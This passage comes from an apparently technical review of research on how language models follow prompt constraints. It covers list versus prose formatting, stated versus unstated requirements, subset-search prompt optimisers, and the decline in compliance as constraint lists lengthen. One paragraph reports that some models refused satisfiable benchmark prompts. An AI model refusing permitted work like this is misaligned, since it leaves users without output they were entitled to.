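Two of the researchers then reviewed every set of shards and corrected it where necessary.

In the FULL condition, the model gets the original paragraph. In CONCAT, it gets the same facts as shards, all at once in a bulleted list, after an instruction to take every bullet point into account. Missing a fact is a bit like missing a constraint, since a model that ignores the melting will answer three hours instead of five.

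The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each of 600 instructions in each condition. Averaging the models' scores for each task gives the following:

| Task | FULL | CONCAT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 72.1 | 65.6 | −6.5 |
| Writing database queries | 87.6 | 80.9 | −6.7 |
| Calling software tools | 90.0 | 89.5 | −0.5 |
| School maths | 87.1 | 86.2 | −0.9 |
| Captions for tables of data | 35.5 | 35.9 | +0.3 |
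| Summaries of about 20 documents (13 models) | 21.9 | 21.0 | −0.9 |

The first four rows are percentages of correct answers. The caption score measures overlap with a reference text, and a judge model scores the summaries.

Overall, Laban and colleagues found that CONCAT scores were 95.1% of FULL scores. The weaker models lost the most, with OLMo-2-13B keeping 86.5% of its FULL score and Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Haiku each keeping 91.6%. Llama 3.3 70B kept 93.2% overall, but its score on Python functions fell from 72.0 to 52.7. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with bullet points on average, but only because of the caption task. DeepSeek-R1's caption score rose from 27.0 to 36.7, and it did not improve on any of the other five tasks.

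This is the opposite of what *EffGen* would predict, since the models that supposedly need bullet points most did worst with them. Laban and colleagues attribute this to the rewording, and suggest that small models handle harmless paraphrases less well. That seems plausible, because "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" is vaguer than the original question and becomes precise only when the model combines it with the target of 60.

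CONCAT changes the layout, wording and order together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of layout. A benefit from the bullet points could cancel out a loss from the paraphrase, but the two would have to be almost the same size in maths, tool calls and summaries for the scores to be this close. It's simpler to suppose that both effects are small on those tasks.

The way Laban and colleagues selected instructions also makes the bullet points look better than they are. Before the main experiment, they dropped any instruction whose bulleted version (CONCAT) scored below 80% of its FULL score. This was a sensible way to remove instructions that had lost information in the splitting, but they had no matching rule for instructions on which CONCAT did much better. The near-equal scores are therefore partly a result of the selection. The filter could only help the bullet points, so it can't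 explain why they didn't come out ahead.

When a request contains only a handful of facts, models seem to find them about as well in a paragraph as in a list. It's less clear that this holds for a constraint such as "no hashtags". In the snowball problem, a model needs the melting rate to calculate the right answer. But it can write a good holiday post without considering the ban on hashtags, so that kind of constraint may be easier to overlook in a paragraph.

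### Coding rules in three forms

Software projects have many constraints of this second kind, because a program can work perfectly while breaking the team's rules about which libraries to use. Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, tested whether the way of writing such rules affects compliance. Each of twelve programming tasks came with six constraints, in one of three forms:

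- a numbered list of full sentences, averaging 428 characters
- shorthand prose such as "CSS Modules only, no Tailwind", averaging 154 characters
- a line of tags such as "[L]TS [F]React", averaging 122 characters

The rest of the prompt stayed the same, and programs checked the resulting code. Tang found no detectable difference in compliance, with 81 to 84 results for each form. The 95% confidence interval extended only about 2.6 points either way, which would be hard to reconcile with a five-point advantage for the numbered list.

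This is a cleaner comparison than the one between lists and prose in MulDimIF, because the same tasks appear in every form. However, models satisfied more than 99% of the ordinary constraints in all three forms, so a better layout could barely raise compliance. Models broke constraints often enough to be informative only when those constraints went against what a model does by default, such as a ban on the usual way of styling a web page. Compliance with those was about nine points lower. The main results also come from chains of three model calls, in which one model's output becomes part of the next one's input. Tang noticed that models turned the tags back into ordinary prose between calls, so the differences in form may have partly disappeared before the last model wrote any code.

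Small changes in typography can also move scores, but not in a consistent direction. Kang and Kim found that rewriting IFEval prompts as dashed lists left Llama 3.1 8B's compliance essentially unchanged. They also tried marking the instructions with asterisks, which raised the share of prompts with every constraint satisfied from 73.5% to 75.3%, and with quotation marks, which lowered it to 72.7%. Out of 541 prompts, that is a gain of about ten and a loss of about four.

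Four of the experiments so far tested Llama 3.1 8B. It gained 3.75 points from lists in MulDimIF, which is within the margin of error, and lost about a point on IFEval. It kept 91.6% of its score when Laban and colleagues used bullet points. Its one clear gain, 8.9 points, came in Purpura and colleagues' experiment, where the list followed the original instruction, so the prompt stated most constraints twice.

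### The same prompt twice

Repeating a prompt in full, with the same wording and layout, tests the effect of repetition separately from anything else a list might do. Leviathan and colleagues found that this produced significant improvements in 47 of 70 comparisons, and they ruled out the extra length as the cause. Their experiment isolates a single factor better than the others here.

The snowball problem shows why repetition could help. A typical model processes the prompt from left to right. For each word, it computes a set of numbers, called a representation, that it doesn't revise after processing later words. In the original problem the question comes last, so the model computes its representation of "20 snowballs in an hour" before it has processed the question.

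When the model starts to answer, it can use every word of the prompt, but it computed its representations of the words before the question without access to the question. In a second copy of the prompt, the model can process "20 snowballs in an hour" with the question, the target and the melting rate already available.

This would explain why repetition helped more on multiple-choice tests when the question came last. Three copies often did substantially better than two on the pair of tasks the researchers designed themselves. On most other tests, three copies did about as well as two, and so did a version with the words "Let me repeat that" between the copies.

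The position of a constraint could matter for the same reason. If a prompt opens with "in lowercase, please" and then describes a long task, the model processes the constraint before any of the task, a disadvantage that a constraint at the end doesn't have. Ye and colleagues' lists always come after the question, while their prose sometimes puts a constraint first, so part of the lists' advantage may come from the order. If so, a user could get that part of the benefit by describing the task first and then stating the constraints in ordinary sentences.

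None of this has been shown for constraints, such as leaving out the hashtags. Leviathan and colleagues used three multiple-choice benchmarks, two sets of maths problems and two tasks of their own. Many of the prompts contain a constraint, since they ask for a single letter in a fixed phrase, but the scores count correct answers. The two tasks of their own were built to show the effect, and they account for 14 of the 70 comparisons. Repetition won at least 33 of the other 56, which is a good result for a method that requires no thought.

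Repetition made little difference once the models reasoned step by step, so if lists worked in the same way, reasoning should shrink their advantage too. Ye and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 with and without reasoning, which allows a rough check. Lists led prose by an average of 8.3 points without reasoning and 7.8 points with it, practically no change. The effect that Leviathan and colleagues found therefore probably doesn't explain the lists' lead. The vague and wordy prose is a likelier cause, since a model can reason at length about "in caps" and still pick the wrong meaning. A paragraph like that is worth rewriting, but the improvement may come from clearer wording rather than from numbering the constraints.

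## Which requirements are worth stating, and what does an unnecessary one cost?

A requirement is worth stating if the model would otherwise often miss it. People who write prompts are poor at telling which requirements those are, and each requirement they add tends to lower compliance with the rest. The most thorough evidence comes from *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often models meet the same requirement with and without it in the prompt.

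### The same requirement, stated and left out

The researchers chose three tasks that a company might build a product around: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code to learners. They collected 60 requirements, 20 for each task. About a third came from prompts that developers had published. The researchers generated the rest by using GPT-4o to list ways a response could go wrong and to criticise responses from three small models. Three people reviewed the generated requirements, and the researchers kept any that at least one reviewer thought important. The travel requirements include using a friendly tone, asking about the user's interests, covering visa rules and warning about bad weather.

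Each prompt consisted of a one-line task and ten bulleted requirements. The first prompt listed requirements 1 to 10, the next listed 2 to 11, and so on, returning to requirement 1 after requirement 20. Each requirement therefore appeared in ten of a task's 20 prompts.

The model o3-mini wrote a script or a checking plan for each requirement, and GPT-4.1 mini carried out the plans. A person reviewed 1,095 verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them. This figure is more informative than most agreement rates for judge models because the researchers sampled passes and failures in equal numbers where they could.

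In tests of Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 points in the worst case. Yet in 41.1% of cases, the model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. Stating the requirement could hardly have helped in those cases, so leaving it out must have lowered the rate by about 38 points on average in the rest.

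### What a model does unprompted

How often models met an unstated requirement depended heavily on its kind:

| Kind of requirement | Number out of 60 | Cases where models met it unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 5 | 70.7% |
| Taken from developers' prompts | 21 | 65.2% |
| Applies to every request | 36 | 53.2% |
| Content | 45 | 39.9% |
| Style | 10 | 32.0% |
| Applies only to some requests | 24 | 22.9% |
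| Found by criticising responses | 25 | 21.5% |

The kinds overlap, since a requirement can concern content and also apply only to some requests. The format figure rests on five requirements, so one unusual requirement could change it a lot. Still, it makes sense that models open with a summary or avoid odd characters unprompted, because those habits suit nearly everyone and developers can train models to have them.

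Conditional requirements, such as mentioning visas when a trip crosses a border, are harder to guess. Models met them reliably in fewer than a quarter of cases, even though the judge counts a conditional requirement as met whenever it doesn't apply. For example, a plan for a weekend in the user's own country automatically passes the visa check.

Most requirements in developers' own prompts were ones the models met anyway, and only 14.3% of these requirements were conditional. The low figure for requirements found by criticising responses is less surprising, because GPT-4o proposed them in response to small models' failures.

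Yang and colleagues explain why developers overlook conditional requirements. Someone reading sample responses discovers a missing requirement only if it applies to the request, the model violates it and the reader notices. If *p* is the probability that all three happen for one response, the number of responses to read for a probability *s* of finding the problem is

$$N = \frac{\ln(1-s)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

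If a requirement applies to 20% of requests and the model violates it half the time, even a reader who never misses a violation has only a 10% chance of finding one in each response (*p* = 0.1). That reader would need to read 29 responses for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, and most people who try out a prompt read far fewer.

Some requirements exist only in one organisation's rules, and even the newest models can't guess those. *FDE-Gym* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 20 jobs, adapted from real projects, in which the model has to improve a customer's software. In one job, an oil company's program must decide which drilling delays a contractor has to pay for, and the answer depends on a rule in the contract. On a scale from 0 (the unchanged software) to 1 (an expert's solution), the three leading models scored between 0.73 and 0.82 when the instructions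 stated the rules, and between 0.39 and 0.62 when the models had to find the rules in documents or by asking simulated employees.

These jobs exaggerate how much harm an omitted rule usually does. The team accepted a job only if following the sponsor's request literally scored 0.2 or less, so the hidden rules had to matter. Models also lost points for asking employees, and the fuller instructions disclosed how the team would score the result. But the models included Claude Opus 5.5, so local rules still need to be stated even though models have improved.

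### Why an unstated requirement is less secure

A model that meets an unstated requirement today may not meet it after an update. Yang, Shi and colleagues compared three dated versions of GPT-4o and three generations of Llama's 70B model. Most results stayed the same or improved, but 22.9% got worse. Compliance fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write product descriptions that a reader could skim.

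How well models met unstated requirements also depended more on the rest of the prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was 8.9 points, more than double the figure for stated requirements. When the researchers excluded requirements that conflicted with others, results for stated requirements varied by only 0.8 points, while those for unstated ones still varied by seven or eight.

This complicates the advice to leave out whatever the model does anyway. If a missing visa warning could get a traveller turned away at the border, adding a line to the prompt is a small precaution. For less serious requirements, Yang and colleagues recommend keeping a list of requirements outside the prompt and checking responses against the full list whenever the model changes. The developer can then add a requirement back to the prompt if the new model stops meeting it.

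### Nineteen requirements at once

Models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt states many of them. When a prompt stated one requirement, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B met it 98.7% of the time on average. When it stated 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama met 79.7%. The drop varied by requirement. Compliance fell by more than five points for 37.5% of the requirements, and GPT-4o's compliance with "use analogies and examples" fell by 81.3 points.

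Some requirements conflict. In 11.4% of pairs, stating one lowered compliance with the other by more than five points. For instance, asking for an explanation that suits someone with little coding knowledge conflicted with asking for a description of the error handling. The researchers attribute many of the other losses to models' limited ability to follow long instructions. That may be right, but the code list also limits the explanation to 500 words while asking for edge cases, side effects, dependencies, setup steps and the order of execution, so it is reasonable for a model to drop analogies to stay under the limit.

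These figures don't fully justify calling it an "anti-pattern" to state as many requirements as possible, as the paper does. The drop from 98.7% to 85.0% covers only the requirements in the prompt, and a prompt that states one requirement leaves the model to guess the other 19. Two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, allow a rough comparison over the whole list. On these, models met 83.6% of stated requirements and 59.5% of unstated ones, which averages 71.6% over all 20 if the prompts stated half the list, as in the main experiment. With 19 stated, models met 78.5% of those. The two results may not come from exactly the same models, but they suggest that stating nearly everything works better than stating a random half.

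A well-chosen half of the requirements could still do better than the full list. As a rough model, suppose stating a requirement raises compliance with it by *g* points and lowers compliance with each of *k* others by *d* points. If all of them matter equally, the requirement is worth stating when *g > kd*. As the number of requirements rose from one to 19, GPT-4o's compliance fell by about 0.8 points per added requirement, and Llama's by about 1.1. With 18 others in the prompt, *kd* is roughly 14 points for GPT-4o and 19 for Llama.

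Stating a requirement is easily worth the loss if it raises compliance by 38 points. If the model already meets the requirement 98% of the time, stating it can add two points at most, and the loss is several times larger. This estimate is rough, because the real decline isn't a straight line and some requirements matter more than others, as a visa warning may well matter more than a friendly tone. But the difference is large enough that a fair amount of error wouldn't change the conclusion.

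### Searching for the best subset

Yang and colleagues automated the choice with what they call a Bayesian optimiser, a program that uses the results of earlier trials to decide what to try next. They started from prompts with 19 requirements and used Llama 3.3 70B, the weaker of the two models. The search works like this:

1. Treat each requirement as a switch, with 1 for stated and 0 for left out. Nineteen switches allow 524,288 different subsets.
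2. Choose a subset, write a prompt that states only those requirements, and run the model on 30 training requests.
3. Check the responses against all the requirements, including those the prompt left out. The average satisfaction is the subset's score.
4. Divide the subsets tried so far into a better-scoring group and the rest, and estimate how often each group states each requirement.
5. Choose a new subset that favours the settings more common in the better group.
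6. Stop after nine prompts and keep the best.

In symbols, the program looks for the subset

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \{0,1\}^n} f(r)$$

where *r* is the row of switches, *n* is the number of requirements and *f(r)* is the score from step 3. Scoring the unstated requirements is essential. Without that, the program could reach a high score by stating one easy requirement and ignoring the others.

Their other optimiser, COPRO-R, has a language model repeatedly rewrite the whole prompt and keeps the version with the highest average satisfaction. The rewritten prompts put the requirements in a more logical order, merge related ones and sometimes drop a few. COPRO-R adapts an existing tool, COPRO, which rewrites prompts the same way but relies on a judge model's overall mark from 1 to 10. The researchers also tried OpenAI's prompt optimiser, which rewrites a prompt once without testing it.

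| Prompt | Code explanation | Travel advice | Product descriptions | Average | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 stated | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% | 79.7% | 315 |
| OpenAI's optimiser | 77.4% | 79.8% | 84.5% | 80.6% | 887 |
| COPRO | 80.4% | 78.5% | 86.8% | 81.9% | 264 |
| COPRO-R | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% | 85.5% | 279 |
| Subset search | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% | 83.5% | 168 |

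The subset search gained 3.8 points on average while shortening the prompts by 43–51%, depending on the task. (The paper's text gives 41–45%, which doesn't match its token counts.) It dropped about half of all requirements but 77% of those about format, as one would expect if models mostly meet format requirements without being told to.

Most of its gain came from product descriptions. On travel advice, both new optimisers gained less than a point, which could be noise. Nine trials is also a very small number for searching half a million subsets, so part of the improvement may come from picking the best of nine prompts rather than from learning which requirements matter.

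COPRO-R's lead over ordinary COPRO has a similar explanation. Checking every requirement is expensive, so the researchers reran COPRO on code explanation with COPRO-R's budget of about $5 per prompt. With 60 trials instead of nine, COPRO finished only 0.2 points behind. Trying more prompts worked about as well as checking each one in more detail, although it took 2.8 times as long.

The researchers also tried a real prompt, a set of 25 website-building rules shared by users of the coding tool Cursor. With a small Qwen model, the subset search removed 72% of the tokens and raised compliance from 44.1% to 47.4%. COPRO-R, which rewrites the prompt, raised compliance further, to 53.5%, but made the prompt 50% longer than the original.

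### Problems a model no longer solves

An unnecessary constraint can do harm that a compliance score doesn't measure. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, tested for this harm using constraints that a model had already met without being told to. They gave each of 21 models maths problems, questions that require combining several facts, and programming tasks. For each problem a model solved, they turned features of its answer, such as length, style or method, into constraints. They then added up to five of these constraints to the original problem and gave it to the model again.

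One of the problems is to find how many crabs three people have together. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved it the first time. The second prompt required, among other things, that it write at least 18 full sentences and avoid the word "metal". The model correctly worked out that the three people have 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall, still solving 91.4% of what it had solved before. The figure was 96.7% for maths, 92.6% for programming and 85.0% for the questions. Many models did far worse, and GPT-4.1 mini still solved only 50.8% of the programming problems it had solved before.

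These losses overstate the effect of the constraints. The researchers retested only problems that a model had solved once, and some of those successes were probably lucky. Almost any change to the prompt would turn some of them into failures, while problems that the model might newly solve weren't counted. As a control, Qi and colleagues had a model reword the maths problems to match the length of the constrained versions, without adding constraints. Six models lost 5.4% of their solutions on average from the rewording and 10.6% from the constraints. The loss from rewording is about half the loss from the constraints, though the researchers call it negligible.

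Claude Sonnet 4.5's 3.3% loss in maths is smaller than the average loss from rewording, although that average comes from six other models. Its 15% loss on the questions is harder to dismiss, but it had answered only 45.1% of them correctly to begin with, so more of those successes may have been luck. The researchers also report no rewording control for that task.

At least one recorded failure seems to have happened because the model followed a constraint. A prompt asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a function with a given name and also told it to include the word "close" in "function or variable names". The model put the word in the function's name. Its code for the task was correct, but a test that calls the function by its original name fails. The constraint was a harmless description of the first answer, but it was misleading when given as an instruction. This can easily happen when someone turns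 a good example into a list of rules.

### Obedient answers with less in them

Explanations and advice have no single right answer, so an unnecessary requirement does its harm there by making models leave out content. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, asked seven models 40 questions, such as how vaccines work or how to prepare for a job interview. They then repeated each question with one of eight trivial restrictions, including bans on commas, on bullet points and on the word "the". GPT-4o compared each restricted answer with an unrestricted one and rated both from 1 to 10 for thoroughness.

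Every model's ratings fell, by an average of 17% for Mistral 7B, 26% for Llama 3.1 8B, 31% for GPT-4o mini, 35% for Llama 3.3 70B and 48% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Ten people with scientific or technical training also rated answers from three of the models, without knowing which answers had a restriction. They found the restricted answers between 17% and 44% less helpful.

The models complied. Llama 3.1 8B avoided commas in 99.2% of its answers, which would be nearly perfect on a compliance benchmark, but those answers averaged 297 tokens instead of 685.

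Shorter answers aren't necessarily worse, and the measured loss in quality depends on how the answers are judged. When a judge compared two of Llama 3.1 8B's answers side by side, the restricted one scored 23.4% lower. When the same judge rated each answer alone, the difference was 3.5%. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that separate ratings miss most of the damage. But direct comparison may also exaggerate it, since a user normally sees only one answer and may find it good.

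In a sample of answers from three models, though, the restricted versions did lose content, keeping only 49.8% of the facts in the unrestricted ones. The models could still write at length without commas or "the". When Llama 3.1 8B wrote an answer freely and then rewrote it to obey the restriction, it kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when it had the restriction from the start.

Constraints more common than a ban on commas had similar effects on the two models tested with them. Telling Qwen 2.5 7B not to open with a phrase like "Certainly!" cut its answers from 448 words to 113 and lowered its ratings by 40%. The same instruction lowered Llama 3.1 8B's ratings by 18%. Asking for a formal, professional tone lowered ratings by 20% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Neither constraint restricts how much information the answer can contain. Companies often include both in their prompts,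 so with a small model it is worth comparing a few answers with and without them.

### Do stronger models lose as much?

That experiment doesn't settle the question, because none of its seven models was a leading model even when the paper appeared. Size alone didn't help, since Llama 3.3 70B lost more than Llama 3.1 8B. The best evidence on newer models concerns one constraint, answering in a format such as JSON.

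*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on maths, science and logic problems. Asking for a structured format lowered average accuracy by 0.9 to 6.6 points in all six open models and by 5.2 points in GPT-5 nano. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did slightly better with the format.

But accuracy can drop again when the task is harder or the format more demanding. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) used a long JSON template with separate fields for the known values, the approach and each step. On hard maths problems, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, mostly because the model reached the length limit before it gave an answer. With four times the limit, it scored 84.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.7% with JSON and 89.3% without.

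Sonnet's result is less reliable than it looks, because two later runs with the same template scored only 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the lower scores to changes on the provider's servers, since the model's other scores stayed stable. That may be right, but it would mean that the finding of no loss depends on when the test took place.

Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Its score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, a net loss of seven problems, which chance could explain. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason before it answers, the JSON score was 94.7%. If JSON lowers the strongest models' scores at all, it appears to do so by a few points on problems near the limit of their ability.

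Constraints that seem harmless individually can also lower performance when combined. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, combined an output format, a role such as senior Python developer, and a warning about how important the task was. On 164 programming problems, these combinations lowered the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by between 3 and 12 points more than the sum of their separate effects. The two GPT-4.1 models showed little of this extra loss, and o3-mini did better with a structured format. The GPT-4.1 models are newer, and OpenAI trained them specifically to follow instructions better, so training again seems to matter more than size.

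For models that do long programming jobs, unnecessary instructions cost mainly time and money. Many software projects include a file of standing instructions for coding agents that describes the code and the team's conventions. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with and without such files. Model-written files made no significant difference to how many tasks the agents completed, but raised the cost by 20% on one set of tasks and 23% on another. Agents scored 2.4 points higher with developer-written files than with no file, a difference that could be due to chance. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable gain in correctness, although its sample was too small to rule out a gain of less than about 10 points.

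The agents generally followed the instructions, and the extra cost came from running more tests and exploring more of the code. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only what the agent can't find in the project's existing documentation, such as an unusual convention. Their benchmark may undervalue even those instructions, because its tests check whether the program works but not whether it follows the team's conventions.

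## What happens as the list grows longer?

The longer a list of constraints, the less likely a model is to satisfy all of it, even if no single constraint becomes harder. Suppose a model meets each constraint with probability *p*, and its success on one has no bearing on its success on the others. The probability that it meets all *n* is then

$$P(\text{all met}) = p^n$$

For a model that meets each constraint 95% of the time, this gives:

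| Constraints | Chance of meeting all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% |
| 5 | 77.4% |
| 10 | 59.9% |
| 20 | 35.8% |

Constraint-level compliance is 95% in every row. To satisfy all 20 constraints in 90% of responses, a model would have to meet each one about 99.5% of the time.

Real lists don't follow this formula exactly, partly because *p* depends on the constraint. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested GPT-4o on one constraint at a time. The model always complied when asked for a title, quotation marks or no commas, but it met a paragraph count 87% of the time, a character count 81% and a sentence count 73%. By the formula, it would meet all three easy constraints at once every time, but all three counts only 51% of the time.

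Failures can also cluster. If a model breaks each of ten constraints in 5% of its responses, 95% of the responses meet all ten constraints when the failures always occur together, but only 50% do when it never breaks two in the same response. If failures are independent, the figure is between these extremes. The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same as the list grows, but in most of the experiments below it falls.

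Judge models also make larger errors when lists are long. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, cites the *When Instructions Multiply* experiments, where a judge model put instruction-level compliance at 65.7% with ten constraints, while rule-based checks put it at 21.3%. Nearly all the results in this section come from rule-based checks.

### Up to twenty instructions in random stacks

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, wrote 22 instructions that a program can check, such as "valid JSON", at most 50 words, exactly five bullet points and no capital letters. They drew between one and 20 of these at random, added them to requests for advice, and repeated this with 30 random stacks of each size and ten requests per stack. Constraint-level compliance fell for all three models:

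| Model | 1 instruction | 5 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 82.7% | 62.1% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9% | 82.3% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4% | 84.5% | 25.9% | 20.0% |

These percentages mean that GPT-5-mini met about four instructions whether the list had five, 16 or 20, while Sonnet met about four, ten and 12 respectively.

The models' ranking depends on the task. When asked to write code with 20 instructions to follow, GPT-5-mini met 44% of them, about the same as Sonnet, and Gemini came last with 34%.

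If the instructions had no effect on one another, all these figures would have stayed near 96%. But part of the drop occurred because many of the stacks were impossible to satisfy. Anand and Chattaraj didn't screen them, reasoning that nobody screens real prompts either. They list 15 pairs that no response can satisfy, such as "at most 50 words" with "at least 150 words", and nine of the 15 involve JSON. That list implies that even a perfect model would average only about 82% on stacks of 20. So impossible pairs account for up to 18 of the 40 points that Sonnet lost, but a much smaller share of the 80 points that GPT-5-mini lost.

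Models should follow a sensible list of constraints better than a random one, and the evidence suggests that they do. GPT-4o still met 85% of 19 requirements in Yang and colleagues' product prompts.

### What the JSON instruction broke

One of the stacks contained eight constraints. GPT-5-mini mentioned a year, produced valid JSON, stayed under 50 words and used the word "therefore". It did not end with a "Summary:" line, open with a title of at most ten words, include an "Assumptions" heading or write only in lowercase.

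Anand and Chattaraj blame all four failures on the JSON instruction. Two were unavoidable once the model had chosen JSON, because JSON can't contain a separate summary line or a heading. The other two look avoidable. The checker takes the first line as the title, so a line break after the opening brace should have made the title short enough, and JSON allows lowercase keys.

Without the JSON instruction, the remaining instructions would still have conflicted, because the lowercase rule clashes with the capital letter in "Summary:". According to the researchers' list of impossible pairs, the best possible score was six out of eight with or without JSON. GPT-5-mini scored four, so two of its four lost points were unavoidable and two were avoidable.

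To find avoidable clashes of this kind, Anand and Chattaraj gave the models every possible pair of instructions and compared the results with the success rates for each instruction alone:

$$\text{interaction} = P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A) \times P(B)$$

A strongly negative value means that the model breaks the pair far more often than independence would predict. For Sonnet, this was true of 26 of the 216 pairs that a response could satisfy, or 12%. (The confidence interval they report runs from 4.6% to 11.6%, which doesn't include 12%, so one of these numbers must be off.)

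In one of the worst cases, Sonnet always wrote exactly five bullet points when that was the only constraint, and always added an assumptions section with at least two items when that was the only one, but it never did both in one response. It probably wrote five bullets in the main text and then listed the assumptions as further bullets. Three bullets for the advice and two for the assumptions would have satisfied both constraints. A person who noticed the clash could fix it by asking for "five bullets in total, including the assumptions".

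Some pairs of instructions worked better together than apart, especially pairs that included an instruction to name sources. Anand and Chattaraj suggest that a required section gives the model a place to put the sources.

The researchers attribute the decline to interference between instructions, but their results only partly support this. GPT-5-mini had fewer conflicting pairs than the other two models, yet its compliance fell the most. They acknowledge in an appendix that the accumulation of instructions must explain its collapse. Rewriting lists of eight or more instructions raised GPT-5-mini's compliance by an average of 11 points.

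### The decline without impossible lists

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, avoided the problem of impossible stacks. A program rejected every combination with a known contradiction, which at twelve constraints meant about 98% of random draws. The 36 types of constraint include exact word counts, forbidden letters and sentences in alphabetical order, so they are harder and odder than what most users want. Fifteen models wrote short texts under one to twelve of them. The table gives constraint-level compliance for three of the models:

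| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% |

Averaged over all 15 models, the share of individual constraints met closely follows 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1), where *k* is the number of constraints. Each added constraint lowers this share by about 8% of its previous value, and lowers the share of responses that satisfy every constraint by roughly 31%. At eight constraints, the models met 41% of individual constraints but satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of responses. The share of responses satisfying every constraint dropped below half at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, at six for Claude 4.7 Opus, and at three or fewer for twelve of the 15 models.

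The data don't show a particular number of constraints at which results suddenly get worse. Vasileva calls this a phase transition, but that term means an abrupt change at a threshold, as when water freezes. A quantity that loses the same share of its value at every step falls steeply at first and then levels off, without any threshold.

Compliance fell most for constraints that require counting or planning. When the list had eight or more constraints, models still avoided a forbidden word 87% of the time but met an exact character count only 4.5% of the time.

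The weaker models' scores are probably too low. Most models had a limit of 4,096 tokens for reasoning and answer together, and Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when its limit was four times higher. The program was supposed to score only the text between two answer tags, but some models often left out the tags, so it scored their reasoning too. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on satisfiable prompts were refusals. GPT-5.5's results are probably the best guide to what a strong model can do, although it also refused some prompts.

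Vasileva argues that the collapse comes from accumulation, not interference, because failures on different constraints hardly correlate. The average correlation between pairs was 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 means two constraints always fail together. The few high values have mechanical explanations. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both an exact sentence count and an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word.

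However, this correlation can't detect the interference that Anand and Chattaraj looked for. Suppose a model meets each of two constraints 95% of the time alone but only 70% of the time when both are present. If the failures are independent of each other, the correlation is zero, even though each constraint has made the other much harder to meet. The steady fall in constraint-level compliance suggests that constraints do interfere in roughly this way, perhaps because each one narrows the wording available for the rest. So the two studies disagree less than their conclusions imply.

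### Breaking a rule by mentioning it

Some failures in Vasileva's data happen because the model mentions the constraint it is following. A model told to avoid the letter "j" may write a whole essay without it, then break the constraint by adding a note that it avoided the letter "j".

In a check of an earlier version of the benchmark, such notes caused 3,721 of 55,962 recorded failures. They caused 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on forbidden letters. Vasileva then had models put the final text between answer tags, which removed most of these cases. In the final results, models broke the forbidden-letter rule by restating it in 210 of 5,267 failures, and the three Claude models produced 130 of those.

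The same risk arises in real work when a prompt forbids a competitor's name or limits the length. A closing remark such as "I kept this under 100 words" can push a text over the limit. Asking for only the finished text helps.

### Can a score predict which lists will fail?

In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) propose a conflict score for predicting whether a new constraint will clash with the existing ones. They distinguish hard conflicts, which no response can resolve, from soft conflicts, which are difficult but possible to resolve, such as writing 300 words without repeating a word.

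They first ruled out hard conflicts as far as they could, and then took each pair of constraints in a list and gave the model a prompt with only those two. They counted how often it broke at least one. The score adds these counts over all ordered pairs and divides by the number of constraints:

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \neq j} c_{ij}$$

For Llama 3.3 70B, the average score rose from 0.24 with two constraints to 2.03 with ten, while the share of constraints the model followed fell from 88% to 66%. Elder and colleagues take the rising score as a sign that longer lists contain more tension between constraints.

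The score rises mostly because of how it is calculated. A list of *n* constraints has *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, so the score still grows in proportion to *n* − 1 after it is divided by *n*. Dividing by *n* − 1 as well gives between 0.22 and 0.24 at every length, so the typical pair is no harder in a long list than in a short one.

If the model meets each of two constraints 88% of the time and the failures are independent, it breaks at least one in 23% of responses (1 − 0.88²), so a value of 0.23 is not evidence of a conflict either.

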